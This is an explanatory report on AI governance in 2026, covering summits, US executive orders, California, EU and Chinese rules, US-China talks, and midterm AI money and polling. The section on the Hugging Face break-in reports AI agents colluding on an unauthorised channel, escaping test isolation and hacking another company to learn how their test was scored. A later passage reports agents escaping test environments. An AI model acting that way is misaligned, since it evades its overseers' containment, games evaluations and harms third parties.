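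Chatham House concedes that crises have not reliably produced good governance, and says the quality of the resulting rules depends heavily on preparation. A crisis could also push leaders in the wrong direction. If a rival's AI caused the damage, a president might respond by building a stronger one. And an AI catastrophe might be too large for anyone to learn from.

Preparation helped governments reach the ozone treaty. When scientists reported the loss of ozone over Antarctica, governments had already been negotiating for several years and had just signed the framework agreement that the treaty built on.

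## What have governments done about advanced AI since 2023?

Since 2023, governments have held four summits on AI, passed several laws and issued many declarations. California, the European Union and China now have rules that bind some AI companies. Governments' promises to one another about AI are not binding, and there is no framework agreement on AI like the one that preceded the ozone treaty.

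### Four summits

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited governments and AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration saying that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration contained no obligations, but Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test models. At a second summit in Seoul, in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to build or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

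The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, was mainly about investment. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France. US Vice President J. D. Vance told the other leaders that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and Britain soon renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

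India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and focused it on bringing AI's benefits to poorer countries. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the summit.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, changed in the same way. In 2023 its members asked AI companies, in a voluntary code, to check their models for dangers before and after releasing them. The G7 leaders' statement of June 2025, *AI for Prosperity*, was mostly about helping small businesses and public services adopt AI and finding enough electricity for it.

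We would expect this change of subject from the evidence on floods and levees, since voters can see a new data centre before the next election. A more generous explanation is that most countries will never build a leading AI model, so their governments had good reason to ask about access to the technology instead of about laboratories in California. Some of the safety work continued without the leaders, including an international scientific report on AI risks commissioned at the Bletchley summit.

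### What Washington asks of AI companies

Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make this mandatory. Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025. That July he released a plan, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarises as accelerating innovation, building data centres and leading "international AI diplomacy".

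In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. This alarmed officials, and the White House reversed course and backed some safety measures, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on reviewing new models before their release.

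The order tells federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a developer can choose whether to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the government helps to select. The order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

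Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access (Defense One, 2026, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*).

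This episode is the best evidence from federal AI policy of what Trump would give up for safety. He chose to sign an order that some of his allies in the industry disliked, but he also seems to have weakened it at their request. The difference between 30 and 90 days may matter little because a company can refuse both, but the change suggests who could sway the president.

The government could start a voluntary scheme within months, without waiting for Congress, and companies that want federal contracts have a reason to cooperate. Intelligence agencies may also know of attacks that a company's testers don't. But the test for whether a model qualifies for review covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was useless for hacking might never qualify.

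The public can't judge how well the scheme works. In August an official said the administration had settled the details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House didn't publish them, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes growing concern about the threats the scheme is meant to address. There may be good reasons to keep a test of hacking skills secret, but it's harder to see why voters shouldn't know which companies take part or what happens when a model does badly.

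A separate presidential memorandum of June 2026 covers the government's own use of AI for national security. It keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for that use, in a chain of command that the White House describes as running from the American people through the president to the soldier. This guards against a machine acting without anyone's authority, but it does less to address the main worry of Davidson and co-authors, that AI systems might obey one person instead of the law.

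### The attempt to stop the states

Trump has gone further in trying to limit states' AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override many state AI laws.

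The administration has a reasonable argument for overriding state AI laws. A company that sells the same model everywhere might have to comply with fifty different sets of state rules, which would be harder for a small company than for OpenAI. A single national standard would solve this problem. But the only federal standard available for testing powerful models was voluntary, so overriding the states would have removed some binding rules without adding any.

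An executive order can't repeal a state law. To override a state law, the administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to pass a new statute. States therefore kept most of their power to act despite the president's objections, and California used that power in 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the independent evaluator METR (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI called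 the break-in a "warning shot".

Members of Congress from both parties responded to the attack with proposals, California sued, and the European Commission asked questions. Trump had already ordered the federal testing scheme in June, so it wasn't a response to the attack. The scheme also might not have prevented it, because a review before release examines a finished model, and these agents did their damage during a company's own test.

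By early December, almost as much time had passed since the break-in as governments took after Chernobyl to adopt a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents. The nearest equivalent for AI was a plan for the United States and China to tell each other about incidents. The comparison is a little unfair, because Chernobyl killed people and spread radiation across Europe, and an intrusion at one technology company gave heads of government much less reason to hurry.

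### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's main law on advanced AI in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest parts apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers.

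The law is modest. A violation can cost a company at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the leading companies. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify unless the agents had also deceived their developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

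Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, after heavy opposition from technology companies. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the state sue over serious harm. The later law required less of developers and had Anthropic's support, so signing it was a small political risk. Newsom could not run for governor again but was a likely candidate for president, so he had reason to care about both donors and his national reputation.

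California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Its central claim is that inadequate safeguards made the July attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A court might reject that claim, but if the state wins, other companies will have a financial reason to secure their tests, even if no legislature passes another rule. A lawsuit also needs no agreement from Washington or Beijing. But it comes after the harm, so it would not help with a catastrophe that left nobody alive to sue.

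### The European Union

The EU has the strongest powers over AI companies of any democratic government. Its AI Act took effect in stages. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document how they built them, and makers of the most powerful models have also had to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce these duties for the first year.

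Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation.

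The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic as early as this month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the European law has the same gap as the American scheme, because it applies mainly to models that a company puts on the market.

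European leaders have also been retreating. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Parliament and the member governments backed new dates of December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies had complained, correctly, that the technical standards they needed weren't ready. Governments were also worried about falling behind the United States.

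The delay did not affect Europe's powers over general-purpose models. Europe probably chose deliberately to keep the rules that fall mostly on American companies and postpone those that fall on thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers. Enforcing the remaining rules is still somewhat risky for European leaders, because Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies, and Europe depends on those companies for most of its advanced AI.

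### China

China regulated chatbots before the United States or Europe did. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to make its output reflect "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video. Amendments to the cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, require the state to improve its monitoring of AI risks.

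These rules bind companies, and officials can keep a product off the market. They require little sacrifice from Xi Jinping, because a ruler who wants to control public debate would want most of them even if AI posed no danger to humanity. They also focus on what the public sees, so a laboratory could train a very capable model for its own use without triggering most of them. An official safety framework from September 2025 discusses the loss of human control over AI, but it is only guidance and carries no penalties.

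China already registers models and tests them for forbidden opinions, and it could use the same system to test for dangerous abilities without creating a new agency. If its leaders decide to, China can probably move from guidance to enforcement faster than the United States can.

Beijing has presented itself abroad as the more cooperative power. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Trump wanted AI talks because he feared China was gaining the upper hand. American officials have said they can hold the talks because the United States is ahead. Each government can tell its own public that the other agreed to talks out of weakness, so neither takes much political risk by talking.

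### A dialogue about "super intelligence"

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The May meeting produced channels for consultation, but their promise was still "uncertain", according to specialists in DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. According to a more hopeful commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), the meeting moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments.

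The White House announced more specific plans from the September visit: a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. According to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the announcement, Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake" and wants American documents to use "super intelligence" for the whole technology. An "SI incident" therefore doesn't have to involve superintelligence in the usual sense.

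China confirmed the dialogue and the channel, but the two governments described their purpose differently. They differed much more in November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name, September | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Dialogue, September | Views on risks and benefits, next exchange by November | Views on risks and benefits, next round in November |
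| Channel, September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Aim, September | Talks must not become global governance | Jointly prevent misuse and abuse |
| Military AI, November | Leaders agreed that humans must be involved | No mention |
| Wider control, November | Regulation could hamper innovation | AI must always remain under human control |

*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a few lines from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives China's version of the September agreement, which closely matches the American text except for the name. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports a briefing where the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". This sounds like a complaint about American limits on chip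 exports.

Giving the American view of the dialogue's limits, Kratsios rejected "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported during the visit that Xi had urged safeguards at the White House and Trump had resisted curbs.

The channel's value depends on what counts as an incident, which the announcement didn't specify. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it's unclear which events would meet that standard, or what each side would have to tell the other. In the July break-in, for example, an American company's agents attacked another company without any government's involvement,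 so Washington could have treated it as a private matter. But if the same agents had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and a quick explanation could have prevented retaliation.

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, which connected two leaders who had just nearly gone to war and expected to need it. But a government that agrees to open a channel may still not answer it in a crisis. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

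### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They held hands and briefly hugged, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls continued (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

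Describing the agreement, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second promise is much weaker. A ship's defences that automatically shot down an incoming missile, or a small drone that chose its own target, would break the first promise but probably not the second.

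China's summary is weaker still. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is Xi's own proposal, not a joint commitment, and the summary doesn't mention the armed forces. China may have agreed to more in private, but a government that wanted to break a private promise could point out that it had never announced one.

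Even the stronger version would be easy to satisfy on paper. If a system proposed 600 targets in an hour and one officer had to approve each, the officer would have six seconds per target, and the machine would be making nearly all the decisions. Neither country could check whether the other's officers had thought about each target, because satellites can't show that. As Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

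Neither leader seems to have given up anything he wanted. American policy already required commanders to exercise judgement over the use of force, and Trump's June memorandum kept them responsible. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise would cover far more than nuclear weapons, which is progress if both governments mean it. It would also get harder to keep as weapons get faster, since a country that waits for a human to decide may lose to one that doesn't.

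Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Nvidia's H200 is the best American AI chip that China can buy with a licence. AsiaOne quotes Bessent saying that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while trying to build their own chips.

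The promise about military decisions required no sacrifice, but the chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales and annoy a government from which Trump wants trade concessions. Trump was willing to accept both for an American advantage. A longer lead might give American companies time to be careful, but Bessent presented the lead mainly as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The controls therefore show that Trump will accept losses to compete with China, but give little evidence of whether he would accept them to make AI safer for everyone.

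The dialogue was supposed to meet again by November, which the Korea Times took to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. Neither Xinhua's summary of that meeting nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate session or any use of the channel.

### What to expect in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit of large economies, on 14 and 15 December. Trump will host the summit at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami that his family owns. Local experts expect AI to be a major topic, according to *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026).

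The G20 summit in Miami is unlikely to produce a new international body. Washington planned to press the other members not to create one, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. Anonymous sources in Patrick (2026), *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, accused the United States of hollowing out the agenda to make the summit a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. Most of the two leaders' unfinished business concerns tariffs, but they could still use the meeting to agree on what counts as an AI incident or to name the officials who would answer the channel, since neither step needs a new body or a vote in Congress.

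### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

On 21 November, two days after Shenzhen, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start writing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts now have two years to produce a text. The governments didn't decide whether the text would be binding.

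The United States had proposed five years of talks ending in a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The American position in Geneva is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the Shenzhen promise, because a government that really intended to keep a human in every military decision would lose little by making the rule compulsory and would gain by binding Russia. But it might reasonably fear that Russia would sign and then cheat, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons.

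The Geneva process is slow because it works by consensus, so any participant can block an outcome. Two years is also a long time for a technology that changes every few months. The experts can build on a draft of possible rules that their chair has circulated since 2024. But their 2023 mandate already required them to finish in time for a review conference in 2026, and governments have only now agreed to start on the actual rules.

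### First steps or gestures?

The hopeful reading is that adversaries have to begin with something easy. Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* thought the September summit mattered, despite producing no major breakthrough, because it set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. The US-Soviet hotline came about a month before the test ban, and the 1985 ozone agreement, which required no cuts in CFCs, came two years before a treaty that required them. An AI incident channel could likewise give officials practice in sharing the facts a later treaty would need.

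A sceptical reading is that leaders make these promises because they give up nothing by doing so. Trump could return from Shenzhen with an achievement soon after losing the midterm elections, and Xi could appear as the responsible statesman. Neither had to cancel a weapon or slow a company down. Berkowitz notes that Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is to beat China. A first step may also fail to bring results for a long time, as emissions kept rising for decades after the 1992 climate convention.

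Weak agreements have led both to strong treaties and to more weak agreements, so history doesn't show which to expect for AI. The ozone agreement grew stronger because the next step was cheap and American industry came to support it. A next step on AI that slowed the leading companies would be expensive, and the companies that weakened the June order would probably fight it.

The incident channel is the best candidate for a real first step, since each country benefits if the other reports an accident quickly. The military promise looks more like a gesture until both governments publish the same wording. This assessment would change if either government used the channel to admit an embarrassing accident of its own, because that would mean giving up some prestige for safety, which neither has yet done in public.

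Binding rules have come mostly from governments that could place the burden on someone else. Europe regulates mainly American companies, and China's rules also protect the Communist Party. California is the partial exception, because OpenAI is based there and employs California voters.

| Act | Does it bind? | What it cost the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | Almost nothing for Sunak, who gained attention abroad |
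| Biden's order on safety tests, 2023 | Yes, until Trump revoked it in 2025 | Complaints from parts of the industry |
| Paris and New Delhi declarations, 2025 and 2026 | No | Almost nothing |
| China's rules on public AI services, since 2023 | Yes | Little, since they also help Xi control debate |
| California's AI law, 2025 | Yes, with small fines | Some industry opposition for Newsom, after he vetoed a stricter bill |
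| Trump's order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Only federal agencies | Disputes with states, including some that Republicans govern |
| Trump's order on testing models, June 2026 | Not on companies | A dispute with technology allies, who won a weaker version |
| EU powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | Yes, with large fines | Risk of American tariffs, and complaints from industry |
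| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No | Almost nothing so far |
| Tighter US chip controls, November 2026 | Yes | Lost sales for Nvidia and friction with Beijing |
| California's suit against OpenAI, November 2026 | Only if the state wins or settles | A fight with one of the state's leading companies |
| Shenzhen promise on military AI, November 2026 | No | Nothing visible |
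| UN decision on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Undecided | Nothing yet |

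## Do voters or the AI industry have more sway over politicians?

A strict safety rule would cost a few AI companies a lot, while its benefits would be spread across everyone. Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that in cases like this the small group usually organises and the large one usually doesn't, even when the large group has more to gain in total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule would cost each of five AI companies $2 billion and be worth $100 to each of 250 million adults. The public would gain $25 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion. Suppose also that every $10 million spent on politics changes the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point. That change is worth $20 million to each company, so any one of them would profit by paying for it alone. It is worth $250 million to the public, but only $1 to each adult. Someone who gave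 $20 to a campaign for the rule could expect to get back two millionths of a dollar, so they would do better to keep the $20 and hope that other people give.

Elections partly solve this problem, because people who are already voting can support a rule with no extra effort. But they need to know where the candidates stand on it, and to care about it more than all the candidates' other differences. If Olson is right, AI companies should organise first, spend heavily and usually get their way. The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first big test of this prediction.

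### Two networks

The companies organised first. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026)). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. By April 2026 the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)).

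The AI industry's main aim is a national law that overrides state AI laws, and Trump also wants such a law. The industry argues that a patchwork of state rules would help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

Public First, a rival network, started a few months later and wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections, but Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gave $1 million to the network himself, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

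Olson's argument doesn't explain why an AI company would pay for a campaign to regulate AI companies. Anthropic may believe what it says about the danger. It may also expect its competitors to find strict rules harder to meet, and an outsider can't easily tell these motives apart. Despite their fights, the two networks both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online, as a news article on Rep. Lieu's House website points out. They differ most over when a federal law should override state laws, and even there they aren't complete opposites.

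### The most expensive primary

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Sledge found that they spent $21.3 million of this, or 42%, on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who had co-written the state's law on advanced AI, was running for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district.

Bores lost in June, as Leading the Future wanted, but Stan reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district still chose a candidate who wanted AI regulation. Bores also lost despite having more money spent for him than against him. Leading the Future had spent about $8.1 million opposing him, while Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (these figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's). Leading the Future didn't celebrate, which a critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds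 resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took as a sign that it knew it hadn't caused the result.

The money may have been meant mainly as a warning to other legislators. Sledge describes Leading the Future as a copy of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules. A threat like this works best when politicians drop their bills for fear of an $8 million attack, so that nobody has to carry it out. After June, though, a legislator thinking of writing an AI law could expect support from a group even richer than the one opposing them.

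Some candidates did well by defying the industry. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to. He attacked AI industry money while campaigning for the state senate, and he won.

The networks' advertisements often avoided mentioning AI. In Texas, a Republican arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found no explicit mention of AI in it, only a line about investing in technology to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination, but his voters can't have endorsed an AI policy they hadn't heard about.

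### What the money bought in November

Leading the Future had about $31 million left for the general election, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), but spent only about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated that, by late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen thinks the companies underestimated how much people hated data centres and feared for their jobs.

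Spending on safe seats suggests that strategists with millions of dollars at stake thought their support might harm a candidate in a close race. Donors may still benefit from this spending, because even a member of Congress who was certain to win may be grateful for the help.

Headlines about the results often combined AI with crypto. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the two industries' super PACs were on the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes about $170 million of the $250 million to crypto. Stan puts the AI total at $79 million across 68 seats. White's race-by-race figures, in millions of dollars, show how differently the two industries spent.

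| Race | AI money | Crypto money | Did the side with this money win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | None listed | 64 | No |
| South Carolina Senate | 4.1 | None listed | No |
| Michigan Senate | 1.0 | 0.8 | No |
| Alabama, 2nd district | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Maine Senate | 0.8 | None listed | No |
| Iowa Senate | 0.2 | 0.7 | No |
| Kansas Senate | 0.1 | None listed | No |
| Wisconsin, 1st district | None listed | 1.9 | No |
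| Texas Senate | None listed | 1.4 | No |
| North Carolina, 1st district | 0.5 for the Republican, 0.6 against | None listed | Split |
| Nebraska Senate | 0.3 | 13.9 | Yes |
| Colorado, 8th district | 1.6 | None listed | Yes |

In the nine defeats, crypto groups spent about $69 million and AI groups about $7 million. The most famous loss, in Ohio, was therefore mainly a defeat for crypto, although data centres were a major issue there and an affiliate of Leading the Future also spent heavily. The AI industry's own big defeat was in South Carolina, where the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Public First, which advocates stronger safeguards, supplied the AI money in Alabama and some of the money in Colorado, with one loss and one win between the two states.

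All nine losing candidates were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. Many of them would probably have lost even if AI companies hadn't supported them, so these results are weak evidence that AI money backfired and better evidence that it couldn't overcome their party's unpopularity.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Fairshake defended its record by saying it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that Fairshake had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. An AI network could claim a similar success rate by spending mostly on safe seats.

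### What Americans tell pollsters

AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults on 24–28 September whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, and 64% chose "too fast" while 8% chose "too slow" (Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties chose "too fast" (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competition with China (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

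Neither party has yet gained much from these worries. When asked which party would do a better job on AI, 23% of respondents chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Respondents disapproved of Trump's handling of AI by 67% to 31%.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026) breaks this down into 38% who were "very" concerned and 35% who were "somewhat" concerned. Making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed AI down, had 86% support. The question mentioned a delay but no price. Support would probably fall if it named a price, as support for a dam did in Bechtel and Mannino's experiment.

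Question wording matters less for Americans' overall view of AI. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways, and more Americans were negative than positive in every one. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a public that wants AI slowed down but not stopped.

Fear of extinction has also become more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. In 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). A Democratic leader may now have more to gain from the issue, but a law that needs votes from both parties could become harder to pass.

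### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They voted against the data centres in 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began with citizens' petitions and that 77% of voters rejected data centre development.

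Ohio had 21 of the data centre measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio towns that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned all data centres. A town in Wisconsin will now hold a vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

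These towns weren't a random sample, since people are more likely to collect signatures where a project has already made them angry. But opposition is common elsewhere too. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community (Texas Scorecard, 2026). A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at about the same time found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. The neutral answers may account for most of the difference between the two polls.

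Olson's argument fits these votes better than it first seems to, because the neighbours of a proposed data centre are also a small group with a lot at stake and can easily find each other. They can stop the project by winning one local vote, whereas no state or local petition can prevent an AI catastrophe.

### What were they voting against?

Voters complained to reporters about water, noise, land and pressure on the electricity grid. In Quinnipiac's poll, the most common reasons for opposing a data centre were electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Democrats in Texas campaigned against a sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion. A local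 organiser said rural voters had noticed that the people closing their schools were also giving billions to data centres.

Jobs are another near-term worry. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll (2026)).

A politician can deal with most of these complaints without making AI any safer. Companies could pay for their own power stations, build farther from houses and give up their tax breaks, and still train the same models. A local ban may also just move a data centre to another county or country. But a long national moratorium would slow developers down, even if voters supported it only because of their electricity bills, because training and running the most advanced models takes enormous amounts of computing power.

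Far fewer people seem to vote on catastrophic risk itself. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. 25% expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both expected extinction and prioritized AI. Respondents who call extinction "likely" may not mean it very seriously, or may think politicians can't prevent it. Either way, a leader who ignored the danger would have lost few votes over it.

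The survey came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so AI may rank higher now. Jain also warns that such figures can change quickly when a danger becomes real. Polls had long shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022.

### Have politicians changed their minds?

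The clearest change so far is in who holds office. The governors-elect of Texas, Georgia and Maine had all called for a pause on new data centres. Georgia's Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates electricity companies for the first time since 1996. Ruddock warns that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race, and voters were also angry about prices, corruption and immigration raids.

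There is less evidence of sitting politicians changing position. Senator Ed Markey promised after the election that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", but he was already a critic of the industry. The new Congress doesn't meet until January, so it has cast no votes to compare with the old one's. In Shenzhen two weeks after the election, Trump, who has never faced voters on AI alone, was still warning against regulation.

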